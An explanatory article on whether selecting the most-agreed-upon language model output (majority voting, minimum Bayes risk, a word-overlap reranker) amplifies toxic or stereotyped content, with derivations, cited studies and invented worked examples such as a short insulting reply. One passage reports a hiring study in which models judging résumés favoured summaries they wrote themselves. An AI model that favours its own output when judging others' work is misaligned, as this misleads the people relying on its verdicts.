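# Whether choosing the language model output that agrees most with the others amplifies toxic or biased content

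## How an output is selected, and what counts as amplification

A language model that receives the same prompt twice will usually write two different texts. Many systems draw several outputs for one prompt and keep the one that agrees most with the rest. Others look for the output to which the model gives the highest probability. Selection amplifies toxic or biased content if it makes such content more common among the outputs that reach a reader than among the outputs the model produced. In 2023, the developers of one selection method wrote that they had not tested whether it does this.

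Suppose a company's help system generates ten replies to each customer's question and sends the one most similar to the other nine. If one in ten generated replies contains a stereotype, customers may see stereotypes in a tenth of the replies they receive, or in far fewer or far more, depending on how closely the stereotyped replies resemble the others.

### From probabilities to text

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

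$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text and $y_i$ its $i$-th token. The model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible texts. Which text the user gets depends on the decoding method, the procedure that turns the distribution into an output.

The simplest method, sampling, draws each token at random according to its probability. Most systems adjust the probabilities first. Temperature does this by rescaling the raw score $z_i$ that the model computes for each token. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, writes the probability at temperature $\tau$ as $e^{z_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}$. A low temperature favours tokens that were already likely: at 0.5, a choice between two tokens at 80% and 20% becomes 94% and 6%. Top-k sampling draws from only the $k$ most probable tokens. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues,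 2026) explains that a fixed $k$ cuts off good options where many tokens are plausible and lets in poor ones where few are. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the number of tokens kept varies. All these settings affect how often an unusual remark is generated, before any method chooses between finished outputs.

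Greedy decoding and beam search involve no randomness. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss a text in which a less probable token leads to a highly probable continuation. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each of them, and returns the one with the highest overall probability, though it can still miss the most probable text. Both are forms of likelihood selection, meaning any rule that favours the output the model gives the highest probability. Beam search works well for translation, but in open-ended writing it tends to produce bland or repetitive text, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says it has largely been abandoned in conversational systems.

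### Selecting by agreement

Consensus selection samples several outputs for one prompt (the candidate pool), compares the finished texts, and returns the one that agrees most with the others (the kept output). In a majority vote, two outputs agree if their final answers are identical, and the most frequent answer wins even with less than half of the votes.

The best-known version is self-consistency, from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 chains of reasoning, and returned the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the output's raw probability gave only 59.9%. Adjusting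 the probabilities for length gave 74.1%, about the same as the plain vote, because the adjusted values barely differed between outputs.

Voting needs answers that can match exactly, and two paragraphs of advice almost never do. Minimum Bayes risk selection replaces the match with a similarity score $u(y, y')$, which might be the share of words two texts have in common or the verdict of a trained metric. From a pool of $N$ candidates it keeps

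$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j)$$

Minimum Bayes risk decoding compares each candidate with every member of the pool, averages the similarity scores, and keeps the candidate with the highest average. The name comes from decision theory, where the aim is to minimise expected loss (here, expected dissimilarity). The procedure takes a lot of computation. With 32 candidates, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) count 32 generations and 1,024 comparisons for every input in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*.

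Majority vote is a special case of this formula. Let $u$ be 1 when two outputs have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. The average is then the share of candidates in the pool that have $y$'s answer. If four of ten candidates end in 18, three in 26 and the other three in three different numbers, the answers score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 each for the last three, and 18 wins. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, used this identity to describe self-consistency and several other methods in a single framework. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, interpreted the "consensus" results for the reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 the same way.

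The choice of output depends on the similarity score, so the score's quirks carry over to the selected outputs. Bertsch and colleagues collect examples from translation. Selection with BLEU, a word-overlap score, favours shorter sentences. Selection with COMET, a trained metric that is not very sensitive to names and numbers, lets through more errors in them. Social traits probably behave similarly. A metric that barely distinguishes "he" from "she" would do little to favour either, while one that penalises any unusual word would count against most insults.

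### Why the most probable text may not be the most agreed-upon

If $u$ counts only exact word-for-word matches between whole texts, minimum Bayes risk selection returns the most frequent text in the pool. With enough samples, that is the most probable text. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) sets out this equivalence formally. Under any looser measure of similarity, likelihood selection and consensus selection can choose different texts.

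The most likely output can differ from the one most similar to the others because the probability of a single meaning is split among its many wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which can express the same answer but compete for probability. Suppose a model gives 3% to the exact reply "I don't know" and spreads the other 97% over thousands of wordings of one helpful reply, none above 0.1%. Selecting by likelihood returns "I don't know", while selecting by similarity returns one of the helpful replies, since they resemble each other and make up nearly the whole pool.

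A text chosen for its likelihood can be rare among a model's samples, and its traits are then a poor guide to those of the other samples. Translation systems provide an example. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. When translating unfamiliar material from Nepali to English, the system produced 1,000 different translations for 86.8% of sentences, so counting exact matches could not single out a winner. For English paired with Nepali or Sinhala, the beam search output appeared among the samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences from unfamiliar material. Earlier research had found that the most probable translation is often the empty string, which contains no words. Eikema and Aziz found that where the empty string appeared at all, it did so about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. It resembles none of the other candidates, so a rule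 that ranks candidates by average similarity would put it near the bottom. These were translation systems from 2020, and a current model answering a short factual question may concentrate its probability far more.

Choosing the output that agrees most with the others can select a text that partly resembles several different kinds of reply. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a support model that has to answer a customer with a faulty router either by listing repair steps or by drafting a warranty email, but not both. From two lists of steps, three emails and one reply that mixed the two formats, standard minimum Bayes risk selection chose the mixed reply, which partly resembled all the others and was the only candidate that broke the instruction. Across 3,000 pools built to contain several kinds of reply, the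 selected output was the best representative of its own kind in 36% of cases with one common similarity metric and 48% with another. Because the pools were divided by design, these figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of how often it occurs in practice. Still, consensus selection need not return the most common kind of reply. From a pool split between blunt stereotypes and refusals, it might select a hedged remark that few of the candidates contained.

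### Choosing a candidate is not filtering

Filtering removes whole prompts or training examples, so it can change how often a trait appears without favouring one candidate over another. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues, for instance, trained a model to score steps of mathematical reasoning, then discarded the training samples whose correctness labels disagreed with the model's assessments. If two prompts have equally large pools of outputs, and 10% of one pool and 50% of the other are stereotyped, the overall rate is 30%. Removing the second prompt lowers the rate to 10%, although neither pool has changed. Choosing one candidate per prompt keeps the mix of prompts the same, so any systematic change has to come from which candidates the rule favours. A training pipeline can both filter and select, so a change in bias at the end of it may have little to do with agreement.

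### Toxic content, stereotyped output and group gaps

Toxic content is text that people or trained classifiers score as insulting, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive. For example, a reply that calls someone an idiot for asking how to boil an egg is toxic.

A stereotyped output attributes a trait or role to someone because of their group, without evidence in the prompt. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a person's name implied he was a man, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave his occupation as "engineer" in 95.2% of its responses. Many men are engineers, so no single one of these outputs would stand out, and the pattern is visible only across a large number of them.

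A group gap is the difference between two social groups in how often outputs about them have a given trait, which can itself be harmless. If 12% of stories about women mention the character's looks and 4% of stories about men do, the gap is 8 percentage points.

Toxicity, stereotyping and gaps between groups should be scored separately rather than combined into a single "harm" score. A stereotyped output can be polite, so a rule that discards unusual candidates might remove a rare insult but keep the polite stereotype every time. Toxicity and group gaps can also move in opposite directions on the same data. Suppose toxic content appears in 6% of outputs about one group and 4% about another, and selection lowers these to 3% and 0.5%. Toxicity has fallen for both groups, but the gap between them has grown from 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

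### Amplification, and the baseline it needs

To isolate the effect of selection, the comparison has to be with the candidate pool. Amplification is the rate of a trait among kept outputs minus its rate in the pool, when that difference is positive:

$$A = r_{\text{kept}} - r_{\text{pool}}$$

Suppose a system draws 20 candidates for each of 500 prompts and keeps one per prompt. If 800 of the 10,000 candidates are stereotyped, the pool rate is 8%. If 60 of the 500 kept outputs are stereotyped, the kept rate is 12%, and the amplification is 4 percentage points. Picking a candidate at random from each pool would give 8% on average, so the extra 4 points come from the selection rule, apart from sampling noise. Greedy decoding and beam search do not create such a pool, so the comparison for them requires separate samples from the same model on the same prompts.

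Most research on "bias amplification" uses a different baseline, the training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a model making certain predictions about some groups more often than expected from the training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the classic example, a system that labels photographs. Women were 66% of the people cooking in its training images and 84% in its predictions. The system returned its highest-scoring labels for each photograph, so the 18-point rise combines what the model had learned with the effect of always choosing the top answer, and a comparison with training data cannot separate the two.

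Evidence is mixed on whether language models' outputs are more biased than their training data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that imbalances in a model's pretraining data were larger in its outputs. But *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) found that text sampled from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was slightly less gender-biased than its training data.

Model outputs can also be compared with society, and they can skew against the familiar stereotype. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared over 1.5 million generated worker profiles with US labour statistics. Women are 20% of American software developers but were 85% of those Gemini 2.5 generated. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar skew in stories by ten models, where the median share of male characters across 106 occupations was below 20%, against 47.3% in the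 labour figures. If a selection rule cut Gemini's 85% to 60%, it would reduce the skew, but the selected outputs would still overstate women's share by 40 percentage points.

Zero amplification does not mean that the output is unbiased. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) makes this point about amplification measured against the training data, and it applies equally to amplification measured against the candidate pool. In the typical occupation that van der Linden and colleagues examined, every profile from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium had the same gender. A selection rule cannot increase the gender imbalance in a pool like that.

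## What a majority vote does to the frequency of a trait

When the candidates for a prompt differ, the effect of a majority vote on a trait's frequency depends on how common the trait is among them. With two possible answers, a short calculation gives the effect.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and "yes" endorses a stereotype. Each sample answers "yes" with probability $p$. The model draws each sample separately, so for a fixed prompt the samples are independent, and the chance that exactly $k$ of $n$ samples say "yes" is $\binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$. The stereotype wins if it gets more than half of the votes. With an odd $n$, which rules out ties, the chance of that is

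$$W_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For five samples, the stereotype needs three, four or five votes:

$$W_5(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

At $p$ = 10%, the three terms are 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, so a stereotype that appears in 10% of the samples wins about 0.9% of majority votes.

| Share of samples with the trait | Share of votes it wins, 5 samples | Share of votes it wins, 25 samples |
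|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.999% |

With two options, voting suppresses traits that appear in fewer than half of the samples and amplifies those that appear in more than half. Comparing each win for the stereotype with a loss by the same margin shows why. A 3–2 win and a 3–2 loss can each happen in ten ways, so the odds between them are $p/(1-p)$, the same as for a single sample. For a 4–1 win against a 4–1 loss, the odds are that ratio cubed, and for 5–0 they are its fifth power. If $p$ is below half, the ratio is below 1 and higher powers make it smaller, so the vote gives the stereotype worse odds than a single sample would. If $p$ is above half, higher powers make the ratio larger, so the vote improves the stereotype's odds.

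A five-sample vote changes a trait's frequency most when the trait appears in 24% or 76% of samples. The vote lowers 24% to 9.3% and raises 76% to 90.7%, a shift of 14.7 percentage points in either direction. Rare traits almost vanish. One that appears in 1% of samples wins about one vote in 100,000. This is the strongest argument for voting as a safeguard, since an insult that the model produces once in a hundred tries would hardly ever reach a reader.

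More samples strengthen both effects. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves a version of this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. When independently trained copies of a two-way classifier take a majority vote, the most common prediction is the same as for a single copy, and the other prediction becomes exponentially rarer as the number of copies grows. If the most common prediction is wrong, voting therefore makes the error more frequent.

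### An older finding, and a newer one

Choosing the highest-scoring answer has the same effect as a two-way vote with unlimited samples, because the more probable option wins every time. Zhao and colleagues describe the simplest case of this effect in their image-labelling study, in which their system exaggerated the share of women among people cooking. A classifier trained only for accuracy on lopsided data, they note, can learn to predict the majority label for everything.

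Their results fit the pattern, though not perfectly. Across 212 activities, the average amplification relative to the training data was 5.0 percentage points, and it was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people. For example, men were 87.8% of the people tuning something in the training images and 100% in the predictions. But only 45.75% of activities showed any amplification, so an imbalance in the data did not always grow in the output.

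Some of the exaggeration may also come from training. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the standard training procedure can fit the majority group first and take much longer to learn what is distinctive about a minority. In one image experiment where the minority made up about 3% of the data, correcting a model that had learned only the majority's patterns took an average of 469 passes through the full data. Researchers still measure amplification against training data, as *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) does for the automated scoring of English learners' work.

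Comparing a model's output with its own probabilities comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. By default, one such model, LLaDA, proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probability. This is a form of likelihood selection, and it makes a less probable pronoun less likely to be kept even when the model has drawn it. It multiplied the odds of the more probable gender by about 2.3, enough to lower the other gender's probability from 40% to 22%.

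The same study also found a case where the more probable trait appeared in a minority of outputs. LLaDA gave a 66% probability that a story's manager was a woman, yet its default method wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories. Che and colleagues trace this second effect to the order of writing. The method first filled in the words the model was most confident about, and those words made the context lean male before the first pronoun appeared. Voting among finished outputs does not have this effect because it does not change the text of any candidate.

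### An average can hide the change

Each prompt has its own vote, so the result depends on whether the trait appears in more than half of the samples for that prompt. The trait's average frequency over all prompts can be misleading.

Suppose that 2% of samples are stereotyped for 900 of 1,000 prompts, and 80% are for the other 100. Returning one random sample per prompt would give 98 stereotyped outputs on average, 18 from the large group and 80 from the small one, for an overall rate of 9.8%. A five-sample majority vote lowers the rate for the large group from 2% to 0.008% and raises the rate for the small group from 80% to 94%. The overall rate falls only to 9.4%, which hides the fact that voting nearly eliminates stereotyped outputs for nine tenths of the prompts and concentrates almost all the remaining ones in the other tenth.

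If the 100 prompts all concern one social group and the 900 all concern another, the gap between the two groups also grew, from 78 percentage points to 94, even though the overall rate fell.

Voting has a similar effect on accuracy on hard science questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples from each of two small models for every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages increased because accuracy rose on a few questions by as much as 66 or 70 points. Bahuguna compares the vote with a single sample from the same model, so these changes come from the vote alone.

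Unwanted behaviour can vary just as sharply from prompt to prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each at various temperatures and random seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the requests got the same kind of response all 20 times, usually a refusal, and full compliance averaged 5.9%. For requests involving copyrighted material, compliance was 45.9%. We can't predict the effect of a vote from that average, because it may combine requests the model nearly always answers with others it nearly always refuses. Complying with a harmful request is also different from writing something toxic or stereotyped, so the study supports only the assumption that rates differ widely between prompts.

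### When a minority wins

With more than two options, a trait can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-sentence description of a character, and 40% of the samples are the same stereotyped sentence. The other 60% are free of stereotypes but split over six wordings, with 10% each. In a pool of 50 samples, the stereotyped sentence gets about 20 votes and each of the others about five. The stereotyped sentence wins almost every time, so the stereotype goes from 40% of the samples to nearly 100% of the selected outputs.

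Self-consistency normally benefits from the fact that an answer can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a correct answer with a 30% share can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. A sum, for example, has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. But the procedure favors the most common answer whether or not it is correct, so a stock phrase benefits in the same way. According to *The Majority is not always right* (2025), voting amplifies errors when the correct solutions are found only among the less common answers.

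Uniform wording may also help safe outputs. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals of harmful requests began with the same few words. Each refusal answered a different request, but the similarity suggests that several refusals of the same request would often look alike. If 40% of a pool consisted of one stock refusal and 60% of insults in six different wordings, a vote would return the refusal, and toxicity would drop from 60% to almost nothing. The wording varied more at very high temperature, where 43% of samples departed from the usual opening within four tokens, so the advantage of a stock refusal also depends on the sampling settings.

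The result therefore depends on what counts as the same answer. If the system first grouped the sentences about the character by meaning, the six harmless wordings would count as one answer and win by 60% to 40%. A graded similarity score falls somewhere between exact matching and grouping by meaning.

### Errors that samples share

The calculation assumed that samples are independent, which is compatible with a model often repeating the same mistake. If the model gives a wrong answer a 90% probability on some question, ten independent samples can all contain that answer. Voting removes errors that appear in only a few samples and keeps the ones that most samples share.

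Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers this can explain. When the vote returned a wrong answer, they measured how many of the samples gave that answer. They then simulated independent voters whose preferences among the wrong answers came from other runs on the same question. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the simulated voters reproduced 81–93% of the observed agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. For five open-weight models, they reproduced essentially all of it on both sets of questions.

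The shortfall for GPT-4.1 may be due to differences in prompts. Those samples came from 53 people who had each written their own, so the model's most likely answer could change from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing for such changes more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME. For the open-weight models, which all received a fixed prompt, the assumption of independent draws with a different $p$ for each question fits the data very well.

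A large majority of samples can therefore agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 samples, 50 for each run of a question. On GPQA Diamond, the full-size GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of runs, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, everyone who ran the model got a result that was both highly consistent and mostly wrong. Drawing more samples on those questions would only make the wrong answer more certain to win. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models get far fewer such questions wrong, but a vote would have the same effect on their remaining errors.

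Outputs can also agree because of a question's format. Ding shuffled the answer options in GPQA Diamond and found that part of the agreement depended on their position. On a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, a majority vote could likewise amplify a preference for whichever option comes first, even though that preference has nothing to do with any social group.

These findings suggest that, for social traits, a vote will remove a slur that appears in one sample out of 20 and keep a stereotyped assumption that appears in 15. But a hostile prompt may draw abuse from most samples, and some stereotypes are rare, so a vote will not always remove toxicity and keep stereotypes. The reasoning studies show how voting treats common and rare errors, but they do not measure how common stereotypes are.

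### Votes among different models

If one model's samples share an error, an obvious remedy is to ask other models, which may not share it. This works to the extent that the models really do err on different questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

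$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 4.2%, and with a correlation of 0.26, 3.3%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations for pairs of models from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26) when they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%), so using models from different companies evidently doesn't guarantee independent errors.

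Adding more models has limits too. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a vote among models whose errors depend partly on a common factor. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.5, its formula implies that a vote among an unlimited number of models would still be wrong on about 12% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right.

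Choosing the panel for diversity helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that panels selected this way returned fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks tested. The reduction was usually modest. It was about 0.9 wrong answers per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and at most 4.3 per 100 on any benchmark.

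A hiring experiment found a much larger effect when the panel included models chosen because they lacked the bias. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) asked language models to choose between two versions of a résumé, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the model doing the judging. After adjusting for quality, GPT-4o's preference for its own text was 82%, where zero means no preference. When two small Llama models voted alongside it, the panel's preference for GPT-4o's text was 30%. Adding the same two models reduced the preference from 79% to 23% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72% to 29% for DeepSeek-V3.

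The large model decides the outcome only when the two small ones disagree. If the small models chose at random and independently, they would disagree half the time, and the panel would show half the large model's preference, or 41% for GPT-4o. Random judges could therefore produce most of the reduction, so a lower preference score is not by itself evidence of better hiring decisions.

This preference is also not a social bias, because it concerns whether a person or a model wrote the text, and the two summaries described the same candidate. The experiment does not show how a panel would treat applicants of different genders or ethnic groups. The small models might well share the large model's leanings on those, and a majority vote could then amplify them. If three independent judges each favoured the man in 60% of evenly matched pairs, a majority vote among them would favour him in 64.8%.

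## A reranker based on shared words, and the question its authors left open

Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, extended majority voting to free-form text by counting the words that candidate outputs have in common. Their method is a reranker, a program that scores finished candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, focused on computer code but also tried it on summaries and translations. In a passage on limitations, they say they did not evaluate whether the method increases the "propensity to select biased or toxic generations", and they leave this to future work. The mathematics of the method partly answers the question, because it determines which texts can be selected.

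### From votes to shared properties

A long output has many properties, and each can in effect be put to a vote among the candidates. Jain and colleagues give the example of a program that should delete from one string every character that appears in another. Of three sampled programs, the first deletes the right characters but returns a list instead of a string. The second returns a string but deletes nothing, and only the third gets both right. Each correct property therefore has two votes out of three.

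Comparing the programs in pairs gives the same result without a separate count for each property. The third program agrees with the first on one property and with the second on the other, so it has two agreements, while the others have one each. For a pool of $M$ candidates, Jain and colleagues define the generalized self-consistency score of candidate $i$ as

$$GSC(i) = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{j \neq i} Sim(i, j)$$

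This is the average similarity used in minimum Bayes risk selection, except that it leaves out each candidate's similarity to itself, so it also includes majority voting as a special case.

For free text, nobody has a list of the relevant properties, so the simplest version of the method uses words as a stand-in. If $W_i$ is the set of different words in candidate $i$ and $V$ is the whole vocabulary, the unigram consistency score of two candidates is

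$$UCS(i, j) = \frac{|W_i \cap W_j|}{|V|}$$

The numerator is the number of distinct words (strictly, tokens) that the two texts share. The denominator is the same for every pair, so it does not affect the ranking.

Two variants also use the model's probabilities. The weighted score gives less credit for a word if the model assigned it a low probability when writing it. The "consensus" variant multiplies a candidate's weighted score by a factor that grows with the average probability of its tokens, so it selects for likelihood as well as agreement.

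Jain and colleagues tested these scores on pools of 25 candidates. The table gives results for OpenAI's Codex-davinci-002. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming problems. ROUGE-2 and BLEU measure word overlap with a human-written text, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task and measure | Random candidate | Shared words | Consensus variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, accuracy | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
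| MBPP, accuracy | 0.536 | 0.580 | 0.594 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-2 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
| German to English, BLEU | 30.7 | 31.6 | 34.0 |

Gains were generally smaller for prose than for code. To find out why, Jain and colleagues compared word overlap among the top three candidates with overlap among the bottom three. The ratio was 1.95 for code on HumanEval, 1.21 for summaries and less than 1.1 for translation. Word overlap is evidently a weaker guide to quality in prose than in code, and it may be a poor guide to tone too.

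### Toxicity as one property among many

The paper's theorems concern an idealised version of the method, in which the number of properties each pair of candidates has in common is known. They assume that the most common value of each property in the pool (the plurality value) is the correct one. Under Theorem 2.2, a candidate with the plurality value on every property gets the highest score. A candidate's average agreement equals the share of other candidates with the same value, averaged over all properties, and that share is largest on each property for a candidate with the plurality value.

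Therefore, if most of the pool is polite, a toxic reply cannot beat a candidate that matches the plurality on everything, including politeness. But if a hostile prompt makes most of the pool toxic, the candidate that matches the plurality on everything is toxic, and the theorem guarantees that it wins.

Theorem 2.1 shows that the method is guaranteed to find the best candidate when there is one property, but not when there are several. In the proof's example, which has two properties, one candidate has the most common value on the first, with a 34% share, but its value on the second has only a 1% share, so its average is 17.5%. A rival has the most common value on neither property, but each of its values has a 32% share, so it wins with an average of 32%.

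A toxic reply can outscore a polite one in the same way. Suppose 90% of the replies in a large pool are polite, and the replies also differ on five harmless properties, such as whether they mention a cooking time, each split 60% to 40%. A toxic reply with the more common value on all five has an average agreement of (10% + 5 × 60%) / 6, or 51.7%. A polite reply with the less common value on all five has (90% + 5 × 40%) / 6, or 48.3%. The toxic reply scores higher, even though the pool agrees more on politeness than on any other property. It would still score lower than a polite reply with the more common value on at least two of the five.

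The guarantee will seldom apply to long replies, because the longer the text, the less likely any candidate is to match the plurality value of every property. If a reply has 20 independent properties and each plurality value has a 70% share, only 0.08% of replies match on all 20, and a pool of 25 contains such a reply about 2% of the time.

Jain and colleagues ran simulations to see how much this matters. When each property had only a few possible values, the selected candidate on average agreed almost completely with the best one in the pool. That is reassuring about overall quality but less so about toxicity, because a reply that differs from the best one only in being toxic would still agree with it on 49 of 50 properties, or 98%.

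### How word counts treat insults and long replies

The word-based score also treats insults differently from the theorems, in which two texts agree if neither contains an insult. The word count includes only words present in both texts, so a text gains nothing by leaving an insult out, and adding words can never lower its score. Adding "idiot" to a polite reply leaves its score unchanged if no other candidate contains the word, and raises it if even one does. Theorem 2.2 therefore does not protect against toxic output when the similarity score is a plain word count. The consensus variant may restore some of the penalty, because an improbable insult lowers the average probability of the text.

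Long texts benefit for the same reason. Suppose someone asks how to cook an egg, and the pool contains four mild replies:

- Boil it for eight minutes.
- Gently boil it for a while.
- Boil it for as long as you like.
- Boil it, then cool it for peeling.

Any two of these share three words: "boil", "it" and "for". The fifth candidate, "Boil water, idiot", shares one word with each of the others. Without the constant $|V|$, each mild reply scores (3 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and the insulting one scores 1.

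If the insulting reply is lengthened to "Boil water, idiot, then gently lower it in for seven minutes. Are you happy now?", it contains the three common words and one more word from each mild reply ("minutes", "gently", "you" and "then"), so it shares four words with each. It then scores 4, while each mild reply scores (3 + 3 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3.25. The reranker picks the insulting reply, although four of the five candidates are mild.

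Correcting for length reverses this result. Cosine similarity, a common choice, divides the number of shared words by the square root of the product of the two texts' word counts (again counting each word once). "Boil it for eight minutes" then scores highest, at 0.52, and the long insult scores lowest, at 0.42.

Jain and colleagues chose not to make this correction. Language models often produce repetitive text, and the uncorrected count favours candidates with more varied wording. On HumanEval, correcting the weighted score for length reduced accuracy from 0.558 to 0.462. Length alone does not explain the gains, however, because always choosing the longest candidate gave 0.441, about the same as choosing at random. For news summaries, the correction lowered ROUGE-2 only from 21.5 to 21.1. A system that writes prose could probably correct for length without losing much quality.

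Whether the uncorrected score favours toxic content depends on how long toxic replies are compared with the rest of the pool. The score puts a one-line insult at a disadvantage but may favour a rambling hostile reply or a long story built on a stereotype, so a test of the effect has to control for length.

### When a toxic minority can win

With any graded similarity score, the share of the pool that toxic candidates need in order to win depends on how similar they are to each other and to the rest. Let $p$ be the toxic share of a large pool. Let $s_{TT}$ be the average similarity between two toxic texts, $s_{NN}$ between two non-toxic texts, and $s_{TN}$ between one of each. The average scores of the two groups are

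$$\text{toxic: } \; p\,s_{TT} + (1-p)\,s_{TN} \qquad \text{non-toxic: } \; p\,s_{TN} + (1-p)\,s_{NN}$$

The toxic average is higher when $p(s_{TT} - s_{TN}) > (1-p)(s_{NN} - s_{TN})$. If toxic texts resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, this gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{s_{NN} - s_{TN}}{s_{TT} - s_{TN}}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that similarity is 0.3 between two non-toxic texts, 0.2 between a toxic and a non-toxic text, and 0.7 between two toxic texts. The right-hand side is then 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the threshold is $p$ = 1/6. Toxic texts would tend to win once they made up more than a sixth of the pool, because they resemble each other much more than the non-toxic texts do. If the non-toxic texts were the more uniform group, as with stock refusals, swapping 0.3 and 0.7 would raise the threshold to 5/6. If both groups were equally uniform, the threshold would be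 one half, as in a two-way majority vote.

The formula compares group averages, but the reranker keeps the single highest-scoring candidate, so a group whose scores vary widely can win with a lower average. In the egg example, which is more extreme, the mild replies share more words with the long insult than with each other, so the numerator is negative and a single toxic reply is enough to win.

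Stereotypes may behave differently from insults. Two stories about a nurse might be identical except that one says "she" and the other "he". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that similarity is 0.80 between stories with the same pronoun and 0.79 between stories with different pronouns. The threshold is one half, so the pronoun used in most of the stories scores higher on average. But if 30% of the stories say "he", the difference is only 0.004, and almost any other difference between stories, such as length, could decide which one wins.

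### What developers of other methods tested

Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) also warn about toxic output in *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, a paper on choosing translations more quickly. Because the method picks from existing candidates, they write, "if the systems generate toxic text, it may be selected". This is true of any method that picks from existing candidates, and it doesn't address whether selection amplifies toxicity. The experiments measure only translation quality and speed.

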